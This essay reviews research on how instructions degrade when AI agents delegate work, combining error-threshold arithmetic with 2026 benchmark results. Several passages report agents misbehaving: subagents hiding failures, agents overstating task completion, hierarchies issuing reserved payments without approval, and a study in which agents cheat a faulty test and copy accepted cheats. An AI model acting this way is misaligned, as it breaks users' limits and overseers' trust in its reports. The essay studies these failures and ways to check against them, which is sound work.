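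Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 also attempted the same tasks in their makers' programming tools, Claude Code and Codex. In these tools, the agent that wrote the code could read the field name directly from a file, and all three models succeeded in reading the documents in all of their 18 builds.

Other recent results suggest the loss can be much higher with smaller models. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model in which the weakening of constraints rose from 0 percent with a single agent to 85 percent when an orchestrator delegated to subagents.

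A subagent can also fail to pass information back to the orchestrator. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), an orchestrator sent a subagent to the World Bank's website for figures on economic growth. The subagent could not open the page because of the site's rules for automated visitors, but it did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

An orchestrator may reject a report even when it arrives intact. In another case from the same paper, a subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator had the year as 2022 and treated the report as wrong, much as the clerks in the earlier example rejected a correct note because its terms were unusual.

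## Whether relayed specifications have a maximum length

Eigen's formula, L_max = ln σ/ε, gives a maximum length of zero for a specification passed down a single chain of agents. Each agent writes one brief for the next, whether the brief it received was right or wrong, so a correct specification has no copying advantage over a wrong one and σ is 1.

A short specification can survive a short relay, but no specification can survive an unlimited number of hops. The table compares a relay with Eigen's model.

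| Eigen's model | A single relay of agents |
|---|---|
| Symbol: a nucleotide | One separate requirement |
| Error rate ε: the chance that a nucleotide is wrong in a new copy | The chance that an agent drops or changes a requirement at one hop |
| Master sequence: the version that reproduces best | The principal's original specification |
| Competitors: mutants that need the same building blocks | None, because each brief replaces the one before |
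| Superiority σ: above 1 | Exactly 1 |
| A damaged copy: one of many versions | The only version that later agents see |

A shared library of prompts is closer to a population in Eigen's model. If people reuse the prompts that worked and delete the ones that failed, good versions multiply and σ can exceed 1. But this selection happens across many jobs, and within a single job an agent passes on a garbled brief as readily as a correct one.

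The error rate is also less uniform than in Eigen's model. An enzyme copies a nucleotide about equally well anywhere in a gene. Agents lose hedges and conditions far more often than names, and they may copy each requirement less accurately when there are more requirements.

### A horizon instead of a threshold

The following formulas for relays and drafts are original derivations from the arithmetic of independent errors, not published results.

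Suppose a principal wants the whole specification to arrive intact with probability at least s. It survives n hops with probability q^(Ln), so the requirement is

q^(Ln) ≥ s

Taking logarithms, and replacing −ln q with ε for small error rates, gives

L ≤ ln(1/s) / (nε)

At ε = 0.001, with ten hops and s = 0.9, this is about ten independent requirements, as in the earlier example of a single line of copies. The same formula solved for n gives a horizon, the number of hops after which the chance of an intact specification drops below s. These are the horizons at ε = 0.001:

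| Requirements | Hops at s = 0.9 | Hops at s = 0.5 | Hops at s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 692 | 2,301 |
| 10 | 10 | 69 | 230 |
| 100 | 1 | 6 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The formula looks like Eigen's, with ln(1/s) in place of ln σ, but it differs in two ways. It depends on the number of hops, whereas a population below Eigen's threshold can keep its master sequence however many times it is copied. Also, the principal chooses s, whereas σ is a property of the competing messages.

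Some current writing includes only the depth. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate the share of a principal's intent that a chain loses after n hops as

1 − (1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.03, the average share of requirements lost is 14.1 percent for five agents and 26.3 percent for ten. Like Williamson's model of control in firms, the formula gives an average share and does not include the length of the specification. At this error rate, the chance that all the requirements in a 20-requirement brief survive five hops is under 5 percent.

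Darapaneni and colleagues offer their formula as a conceptual model with assumed parameters. They also propose that no agent should receive wider authority than the agent that delegated to it. This limits the damage a garbled brief can do but does not make the brief more accurate.

### Several drafts and a perfect check

Selection can enter a relay if agents write more than one draft. Suppose every agent writes k drafts, and a perfect check discards all those that contain an error. Each intact draft then goes to an agent of its own, which again writes k drafts. An intact message leaves kQ intact drafts on average, so their expected number grows from hop to hop if k × q^L is greater than one, or

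L < ln k / ε

With five drafts and ε = 0.001, the limit is about 1,600 requirements. This is a true threshold because only intact drafts are copied further. The number of drafts takes the place of superiority, much as the number of teachers did in the model of learned skills.

This limit is closer to the extinction threshold that Bull and colleagues described than to Eigen's error threshold. Damaged drafts cannot crowd out intact ones, because the check removes them. If the specification is too long, the relay runs out of acceptable drafts.

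Even below the limit, all intact drafts can be lost by chance in the first few hops. With 1,000 requirements and five drafts per agent, this happens about 16 percent of the time. In the other 84 percent of cases, intact drafts multiply indefinitely. Their average number grows by a factor of 1.84 per hop and passes 400 after ten hops, and each needs its own agent to write five more drafts. That would be too expensive, so a practical system would keep one intact draft and discard the rest.

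With only one draft kept, the threshold disappears again. The relay survives a hop if at least one of the k drafts is intact, which has probability

1 − (1 − Q)^k

For 1,000 requirements and five drafts, the chance that the message survives one hop intact is 0.90. It falls to 0.34 over ten hops and 0.005 over fifty. This is far better than with single drafts, where the chance over ten hops is about one in 20,000, but it still decays exponentially. Keeping one draft reduces the population to a single message at every hop, so the relay will eventually lose its last intact copy by chance, much as in Muller's ratchet.

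More drafts can postpone this for a long time. This table shows roughly how many an agent would have to write at each hop for a 90 percent chance of success, again at ε = 0.001:

| Requirements | Chance that one draft is intact | Drafts per hop, 10 hops | Drafts per hop, 1,000 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 10 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 14% | 32 | 64 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 680 | 1,360 |

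In this model, a hundred times as many hops only doubles the number of drafts, but for long specifications, every additional 2,300 requirements multiply it by ten. The growing number of drafts therefore puts a practical limit on length, even though there is no sharp threshold.

These numbers are too favourable because they assume a perfect check and drafts that fail independently. A perfect check needs access to the original specification and is hard to build. Drafts also seem unlikely to fail independently if the same model writes all of them.

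A model's repeated attempts at a task may not be independent. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write texts that met up to twelve constraints at once, and a program checked each constraint. Keeping the best of a model's five attempts let it handle only one or two more constraints before its success rate collapsed. Based on the average curve for all 15 models, five independent attempts should have added three or four. The comparison is rough, because an average can hide large differences between models, but it suggests that a model tends to repeat its failures. In a relay, five drafts from one model would then help less than five independent drafts.

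### Documents that go through many edits

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested a similar process with documents instead of specifications. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents, such as recipes, accounting ledgers and crystallography files, from 52 professional fields.

Measuring the damage from a long series of edits normally requires a correct version of the document after each one. The researchers avoided this by using edits that a second instruction can reverse. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, the same model merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Ten round trips make a relay of 20 interactions, and each session receives only the documents that the previous one left.

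A program then compares the content of the final document with the original. A recipe's score drops if 200 grams of butter becomes 800 grams, but not if it becomes 0.2 kilograms. The score is therefore close to the share of correct symbols and does not measure the chance that a document is intact.

After 20 interactions, the 19 models had preserved half of the content on average. The best three were Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.9 percent, Claude 4.6 Opus at 73.1 percent and GPT 5.4 at 71.5 percent.

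### The effect of document size

The experiment most relevant to length used GPT 5.4 and documents from five fields, including calendars, playlists and spreadsheets. For each field, Laban and colleagues started with a document of about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and removed entries to make shorter versions. All versions of a document went through the same edits. The last column below is calculated from the score after 20 interactions, assuming a steady loss.

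| Document size in tokens | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Average loss per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3% | 95.9% | 91.4% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 | 98.4% | 91.9% | 89.9% | 0.5% |
| 4,000 | 94.1% | 83.1% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| 6,000 | 98.7% | 84.0% | 72.3% | 1.6% |
| 8,000 | 94.1% | 74.2% | 67.4% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 90.1% | 72.2% | 59.9% | 2.5% |

Per-symbol fidelity, q, fell as the documents grew. The largest documents lost 40 percent of their content and the smallest under 9 percent. If errors were independent and q did not change with length, all six sizes would have the same score. The largest documents were ten times as long as the smallest, so they lost about 47 times as much content in total.

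Between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, the loss per interaction rose almost in proportion to size. If the error rate in a relay of specifications behaved the same way, it could be written as ε = cL, where c is a constant, and the horizon formula would become

L ≤ √(ln(1/s) / (cn))

Doubling the length of a specification would then divide its horizon by four instead of two. The horizon would shrink faster with length than Eigen's arithmetic implies, but still gradually, with no length at which the content suddenly disappears.

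Results from one model and five fields are weak evidence for a general law, and the scores are noisy. After two interactions, the 6,000-token documents had the best score of all. Token count is also a poor measure of the number of requirements. A longer document has both more entries to track and more text to read, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

The number of requirements and the amount of unneeded text probably both matter. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models had to report the latest value of several changing items. With the length of the text held constant, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when there were two items, but was right less than 5 percent of the time when there were 46. In the main DELEGATE-52 experiment, each model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that it did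 not need. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score after 20 interactions from 71.5 to 77.8 percent. This extra text does not add to L, which counts only requirements, but it can lower q.

### Slower loss and sudden failures

Loss slowed as the relays grew longer. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score was 72.9 percent after 20 interactions and 58.7 percent after 100. If loss had continued at the rate of the first 20, the final score would have been about 21 percent. The average loss per interaction was 1.6 percent over the first 20 interactions and 0.3 percent over the next 80.

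Part of the slowdown may come from the design. Each document had only five to ten different edits, so the longer relays repeated them many times. In a separate comparison, GPT 5.4 preserved 87.1 percent after 20 interactions when it repeated a single edit and its reversal, but 66.9 percent when it cycled through different ones. A relay that kept introducing new tasks might therefore show less of a slowdown.

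Averaging over documents that degrade at different rates also produces a slowdown. Suppose half the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 5 percent at every interaction. The average share retained falls quickly at first and then levels off toward 50 percent, even though neither group's rate of loss has changed. DELEGATE-52 mixes fields in which models make almost no errors with fields in which they make many, so its average should flatten somewhat.

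The losses were also uneven. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least ten points. These failures caused 80.9 percent of GPT 5.4's total loss and up to 97 percent for other models. After 20 interactions, 55 percent of GPT 5.4's relays contained at least one critical failure.

Independent errors would not produce this pattern. At an error rate of 3.3 percent per round trip, GPT 5.4's average, a document with 500 entries would lose about 16 each time, usually between 8 and 25. It would practically never lose 50 entries, or ten points. The actual failures must have damaged many entries together, for instance when a model merged several files and left one out.

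Such failures offer another explanation for the effect of document size. A model may copy each entry just as carefully in a large document but have more chances to make a single mistake that ruins a fixed share of the content. The average share lost would then rise with length, as it did in the experiment. The difference matters to a principal because many small errors would damage nearly every long document, whereas a few large ones would leave some copies almost intact and others badly damaged, with few near the average score.

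### What DELEGATE-52 leaves open

The score covers a complete round trip, so it doesn't distinguish errors in the edit from errors in its reversal. It can also be too high, because a partial edit is easier to reverse. In an analysis of individual steps, the models completed only part of the requested edit in about one case in six.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test of work with little human checking. According to Microsoft, the benchmark did not measure whether users got what they wanted, and commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. In Microsoft's own test, GPT 5.4 scored 71.5 percent without tools and 68.3 percent with a basic set for running code and editing files. Microsoft cautions that this simple set-up should not be taken as representative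 of systems designed for particular work.

Python code was a clear exception to the general result. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved it without loss, and the average loss was below 1 percent. It was the only field in which most models scored above the researchers' standard of 98 percent. In an analysis of GPT 5.2, the model generally did better with repetitive, structured documents than with ordinary prose. A prose specification is therefore closer to the harder documents, but reissuing a brief is easier than reorganising it, and a strong model lost practically nothing in the twelve-fact relays.

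The newest models in the test came out in early 2026, and scores have risen quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o preserved 14.7 percent of the content, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5 percent. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to later models, and it is more useful to test whether those models still lose a larger share of longer documents.

### How many instructions one agent can follow

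A perfectly relayed specification still fails if the last agent cannot follow all of it. Benchmarks of instruction following do not test copying, but they show how q may change with L within a single agent.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) introduced IFScale, the best-known benchmark for that question. A model must write a business report that includes up to 500 given words, such as "customer" and "logistics". At 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68 percent. Some models were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got much worse, while others declined steadily from the start.

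These results are out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 re-run by Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, found that newer models could include all 500 words. The best ones failed only when the test was made ten times harder. GPT 5.5 still included 99 percent of 5,000 words, apart from a dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000. Models now often fall short for reasons other than forgetting. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its whole output on reasoning and wrote little or no report, and GPT 5.5 sometimes replied that a coherent report could not include 4,000 compulsory words.

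A score of 99 percent at 5,000 words means about 50 missing words. And as Arize acknowledges, including a word is a very simple instruction. With more varied instructions, the numbers are far lower. Vasileva used 36 types of constraint, such as avoiding a certain letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs or making each sentence longer than the last. GPT 5.5 was again the best model, but its chance of meeting every constraint fell below 50 percent at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, it fell below 50 percent at three or fewer.

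The same model can therefore include almost all of 5,000 required words but fail half the time to meet seven constraints together. Part of the gap arises because one test counts the share of instructions followed and the other requires all of them. But if the seven constraints are independent, a 50 percent chance of meeting them all implies only about a 91 percent chance of meeting each. The kind of instruction matters more than the number. A model can add a missing word anywhere in a report, while a ban on the letter "e" applies to every word it writes. The number of requirements is a useful measure of length only if they are about equally difficult.

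Vasileva also found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, as the formula q^L assumes. However, q itself fell as she added constraints. Averaged over all the models, the chance of meeting any one of L constraints was

0.72 × 0.922^(L−1)

With eight constraints, models meet each one 41 percent of the time on average. If every model and constraint were average, the chance of meeting all eight would be below 0.1 percent. The actual figure was higher, at 5.7 percent, probably because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones. Within a single model, each new constraint can fail itself and also makes the others more likely to fail. DELEGATE-52 showed a similar pattern for document size.

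Kutomanov tried to give such limits a common unit. He gave the older model GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaced one word with another, so the rules were equally simple and a program could check every replacement. After about 640,000 replacements, he estimated that the model could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95 percent accuracy. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number fell to 18 or 19.

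This capacity, like the horizon of a relay, depends on the standard chosen. At 95 percent accuracy per rule, a text that used each of 38 rules once would be completely correct only about 14 percent of the time. Kutomanov also reviews a test by Eliav in which five models had to follow between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost all of their answers broke at least one.

The method of checking answers can also make a large difference. In a study by Harada and colleagues that Kutomanov describes, a language model rated 65.7 percent of answers as following all ten instructions, while a program found that only 21.3 percent did. If the perfect check in the draft model were replaced by a language model of this kind, it would accept many damaged drafts.

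### Effective length

Readers can fill in some requirements that are lost when a specification is relayed. If a brief for a database migration loses the instruction to make a backup first, a competent agent will probably make one anyway, but no agent can guess a lost instruction to leave one particular customer's records until Friday. The effective length of a specification can therefore be defined as the number of details that a reader could not infer from general knowledge and the rest of the message.

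To make this more precise, let r_i be the probability that a reader correctly supplies requirement i when it is missing. A requirement that every reader would supply has r_i = 1, and one that nobody could guess has r_i = 0. Then

L_eff = Σ (1 − r_i)

where the sum covers all L requirements. If errors are omissions that strike independently, L_eff takes the place of L in the horizon formula.

Suppose a brief has 40 requirements, of which 34 are standard practice and six are specific to the job. At an error rate of 0.01 per requirement at each hop, the chance that all 40 survive five hops is 13 percent. If readers can always supply the 34 standard ones, only the other six need to survive, and the chance rises to 74 percent.

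In a close parallel from biology, Szilágyi and colleagues calculated an error threshold for short RNA sequences, counting every sequence that folds into the same structure as intact. A harmless mutation stays in the sequence, but an agent that supplies a missing requirement can put it back into the message.

An agent that infers details from standard practice may also "correct" an unusual requirement that the brief states correctly, as the clerks did with the client who had 60 days to pay. The details that make up the effective length are therefore likely to have a higher error rate than the rest. If the rate for the six peculiar requirements is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the chance that all six survive five hops falls from 74 to 55 percent.

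Inference also helps less when a requirement is wrong instead of missing. An agent may notice a gap and fill it, but a plausible wrong date is harder to notice. In DELEGATE-52, missing content accounted for at least 70 percent of the damage by the weakest models, but only 22 to 27 percent of the damage by Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Opus. Most of the damage by these stronger models was incorrect content. For such errors, the full length L is the safer number to use.

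The effective length of a brief depends on the reader, and a principal can easily underestimate it. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an agent that closes support tickets without resolving them because it was told to "resolve tickets quickly". The principal presumably thought it too obvious to add that the customer's problem should be fixed. One way to estimate effective length is to delete one requirement at a time, give the rest to an agent and check whether its plan still includes the missing one. The effective length for that agent consists of the requirements it fails to supply, and a different model may need more of them stated.

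## What can take the place of selection in delegated work

Suppose a relay has lost a requirement that no reader could infer, such as the order to leave one customer's records until Friday. A common remedy is to add a reviewer, an agent that reads the final brief again and looks for mistakes. Ao and colleagues proved a limit on what this can achieve. A reviewer who has only the relayed message M cannot make a better decision than the best one that M already allowed. If the reviewer also has some further evidence W, such as the result of a test, then

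V(M, W) ≤ V(M)

where V is the lowest average loss that anyone with the given evidence can achieve. V cannot rise, because a reader can always ignore W. It falls for at least some decisions if W contains information about the right answer that is missing from M.

A second reading can still help, because a reviewer may notice a line that the first agent skipped or a budget that does not add up. But rereading the brief cannot recover the Friday deadline if it is no longer there.

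Ao and colleagues also tested the value of new evidence. They asked GPT-4.1 mini 200 four-option questions about fictional entities, whose details it could not have learned in training. It answered 24.3 percent correctly on its own and 82.7 percent with a tool to look up the entities. On ordinary exam questions, most of which the model could already answer, access to Wikipedia did not help. It scored 87.2 percent with Wikipedia and 90.7 percent without, though they instructed it to think step by step only when it did not have Wikipedia.

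An executable test can restore part of a lost specification if someone writes it from the original and a program runs it unchanged. The test is in effect a second copy of some requirements, one that no agent rewrites along the relay. It also shows what the agents did, which their own reports often get wrong. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, gave seven models 87 practical tasks. The rate of claimed completion exceeded the pass rate on the official tests by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points.

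Li and colleagues then turned the original instructions into checks and let agents finish only when their work passed. The average pass rate rose from 61.1 to 73.1 percent. Some of this gain probably came from the feedback and the chance to make repairs. The checks covered only requirements the system could reliably verify, and the system still accepted failing work in 12.8 percent of runs.

### Showing agents the original again

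Re-grounding is the most direct way to recover lost details. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured its value in *The Decomposition Tax*, using 21 open-weight models and two sets of mathematics problems. In their main four-stage pipeline, the first stage lists the quantities in a problem and what must be found, and later stages set up the arithmetic and solve it. They compared a version in which each later stage received only the previous stage's output with one in which it also received the original problem, keeping the models and each stage's instructions the same.

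Re-grounding made the largest difference for Gemma 3 12B on one set of problems, where it raised the share solved from 15.0 percent to 55.5 percent. The same model solved 79.5 percent when it handled each problem in a single call. Across the comparisons in which a single call beat the pipeline by more than five percentage points, re-grounding recovered a median of 63 percent of the gap.

To check whether the benefit came from the longer prompt, Bu and colleagues replaced almost every word of the problem with a blank. This recovered none of the benefit. Leaving half the words visible recovered almost none, and leaving three-quarters visible recovered only 15 to 40 percent, depending on the model. The benefit did not rise in proportion to the share of words left visible, probably because a problem missing one essential detail is often as unsolvable as one missing several.

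A pipeline should reintroduce the original after the step that loses information. In another pipeline, Bu and colleagues found that the main loss occurred between two stages. For Gemma 3 12B, showing the problem to the stage after the loss recovered 23.5 of the 25 points of accuracy recovered by showing it to every stage. Showing it to the stage before the loss lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Showing it after the loss worked better for all seven models tested, on both sets of problems. The data processing inequality explains why, since whatever the earlier stage learns from the original still has to pass through the same lossy message.

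Re-grounding shortens the chain of copies rather than selecting among competing versions of a specification. If an agent at the fiftieth hop receives the original word for word, it is one reading away from the principal instead of fifty. With 100 requirements and ε = 0.001, the chance that it works from an intact specification rises from under 1 percent to 90 percent. If agents see the original only at every tenth hop, that chance falls to 37 percent by the end of each stretch, then recovers when the next agent reads the original.

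Having each agent read the original does not make the whole job safe. If fifty agents each have a 90 percent chance of reading it correctly, the chance that all of them do is still under 1 percent. But a later agent no longer inherits an earlier agent's misreading, though it may inherit work based on that misreading.

In these experiments, re-grounding added only about 17 percent to the number of tokens in a typical comparison. A long specification would add more, and agents may copy it less accurately if much of it is irrelevant to their part of the work. A better handoff can also prevent much of the loss. In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues told the stage that listed the quantities to include "every relationship stated between them". The benefit of re-grounding for Gemma 3 12B then fell from 36.5 points to 7.0, because less was missing.

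These effects may not be the same size in other work. On the one task outside mathematics that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, but these involved only two models. Their rule for predicting which stage would benefit most also failed on new pipelines, so a developer has to test the stages one at a time. Even with re-grounding at every stage, the pipelines scored about seven points below a single call on average, so it may be a mistake to divide up a task that one agent can do alone.

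### Checking actions against the original request

An agent can also know a restriction and break it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MASDRIFT* with 600 office tasks in which the user reserves certain actions. For instance, agents may check a company's pending payments and draft a batch, but may not issue any payment until the user approves. The agents have tools for both the permitted and the reserved actions, and nobody tries to trick them.

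The table shows averages over five models. In a hierarchy, supervisors divide the work and only the workers at the bottom use the tools. Peers can hand work to one another without a supervisor.

| Arrangement | Workers | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks in which the restriction was weakened or lost | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 0.4% | not applicable | 85.1% |
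| Peers | 8 | 0.6% | 9.9% | 85.7% |
| Hierarchy, one level | 2 | 2.7% | 14.7% | 93.9% |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 4 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 98.1% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 8 | 19.8% | 12.9% | 98.6% |

Unauthorised actions rose steeply as the hierarchies deepened. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents, more handoffs and more tool calls, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth. The number of workers alone probably does not explain the rise, since eight peers almost never took an unauthorised action.

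Restrictions were not lost more often in deeper hierarchies, and more than 70 percent of the losses happened at the first handoff. These results do not support explaining the rise from 2.7 to 19.8 percent by copying errors that add up from hop to hop. For four of the five models, unauthorised actions in the deepest hierarchy were also far more common than lost restrictions (33.5 percent against 1.3 percent with Qwen3.7 Plus). In most of these cases, the restriction apparently reached the agent that broke it. The language model that judged whether restrictions had survived missed about a sixth of the losses that human raters found, which is too few to explain the gap.

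GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. Its hierarchies lost the restriction in 35 to 64 percent of tasks but took an unauthorised action in only about 1 percent. When Xu and colleagues combined a Sol manager with workers running the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate of unauthorised actions rose to 24.9 percent, compared with an average of 9.4 percent in all-Nano hierarchies. Losing the restriction at the handoff probably mattered in the mixed teams, because Nano workers often took the reserved actions without it, while Sol workers usually avoided them.

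Xu and colleagues compared two ways of controlling the agents' actions. In both, a separate agent reads the user's request and writes a rule for every tool that allows its use immediately, allows it only after approval, or forbids it. One method keeps these rules outside the hierarchy and checks each action against them. The other passes the rules down with the work, and each agent may tighten them for the next agent but never loosen them.

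Passing the rules down stopped all unauthorised actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5 percent of the tool calls the tasks required and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 points. Checking against the original request blocked at most 3.5 percent of required calls. It reduced unauthorised actions for every model without eliminating them.

Restrictions accumulate as the rules pass down the hierarchy. A manager may forbid a tool without foreseeing that a worker will need it, and nobody further down can restore it. If each handoff wrongly forbids a necessary tool with probability 0.2, about half of such tools are unavailable after three handoffs. The outside check avoids this problem because it always uses the rules from the original request.

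The check can also stop an agent that has read the restriction and ignores it, which re-grounding alone cannot do. It is harder to judge how well the check worked in these tests than how the two methods compare, because Xu and colleagues automatically approved every action that the check referred to the user. A real user who refused some of those requests would prevent more violations.

### Voting in long tasks

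Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025) used voting to complete the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one error per thousand moves has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

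Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to new agents, all running on GPT-4.1 mini. The agents voted until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At p = 0.999, a lead of two votes gives a 35 percent chance of getting every move right, and a lead of three gives 99.9 percent. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without error.

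Every agent received a fresh copy of the full strategy, along with the current position of the disks and the previous move. This re-grounding preserved the strategy, so voting only had to keep errors out of the moves and positions. If all the voters had read the same garbled strategy, they would mostly have agreed on the wrong moves, because a vote can remove errors that individual voters add but can't restore a detail that is missing from everything they read.

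Shared errors are dangerous even when the source is intact. Suppose that at one step in 100,000, most of the votes go to the same wrong move. A million-step task would contain about ten such steps. The right move would win each of them less than half the time, so the chance of success would be at best about one in 1,000. Requiring a larger lead would reduce that chance further, because the wrong move would win those votes even more reliably.

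Meyerson and colleagues found some shared errors. Very long or badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong, and when these were not filtered out, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. They therefore discarded such answers, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting. In an earlier test, the model attempted the same 10,000 steps twice, and no step failed both times. This is weak evidence of independence because, with about one error per thousand steps, two independent runs would share only 0.01 failed steps on average. The test could therefore rule out only a large overlap.

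On other tasks, models' errors overlap much more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

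If n voters' errors have a correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes, a formula that *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies to groups of related models. At ρ = 0.3, 15 voters are worth about three, and even an unlimited number are worth no more than 3.3.

Using models from different companies may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, this happens with probability

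p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both error rates are 10 percent, the chance that both models are wrong is 1 percent if their errors are independent and 3.7 percent if ρ is 0.3. Gorbett and colleagues estimated models' judgements from their internal activity. By one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. By another method, shared acceptance rose slightly. Diversity did so little because two inaccurate models will often be wrong together even if their errors are unrelated, as the first term in the formula shows. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than one from a different company.

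### Selection for the wrong thing

Tests and votes can also create selection if other agents build on the work that passes. But selection preserves a specification only if it rewards following the specification. In Spiegelman's experiments, for example, selection for fast copying removed the genes that the virus needed outside the test tube.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a case in which the check rewarded breaking the rules. He gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. An agent could pass it only by cheating, for example with code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. Every agent had instructions not to cheat, and to stop and report the problem if it could not complete the task as specified.

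Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their colleagues' earlier work, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work.

The specification was intact throughout, so showing it again would probably have achieved little. The problem was that an automatic check rejected the faithful version and accepted its competitor. In Eigen's terms, this gave the faithful version a superiority, σ, below one. A version survives only if σQ > 1, where Q is the probability of copying it without error. Since Q cannot exceed one, the faithful version fails this condition even if copying is perfect. Suppose a cheat and an honest solution start out equally common and agents copy both perfectly,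 but the cheat leaves twice as many copies each round. After ten rounds, there are about a thousand cheats for every honest solution.

The comparison with Eigen's model is not exact, since nothing reproduced in the biological sense. The agents wrote their own code and copied a method. Cheats also spread without being accepted. In networks of 256 agents where no work carried a label, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats still showed how to pass the test, and 34 percent of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated.

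Most of the experiments used a single model, and the results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also built the fault into every task, so his results do not show how often agents would encounter such a test in ordinary work.

A note in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating when the cheat carried no label. With one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, however, 82 percent cheated despite a warning.

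Starting again with a new agent also helped. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent among agents who had never seen a cheat accepted.

Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. This would remove the reward for recognising visible tests, but hidden tests protect only the requirements they cover. If they check that a batch of payments adds up but not whether anyone has already issued it, an agent that issues the batch without approval will pass as easily as one that waits for approval.
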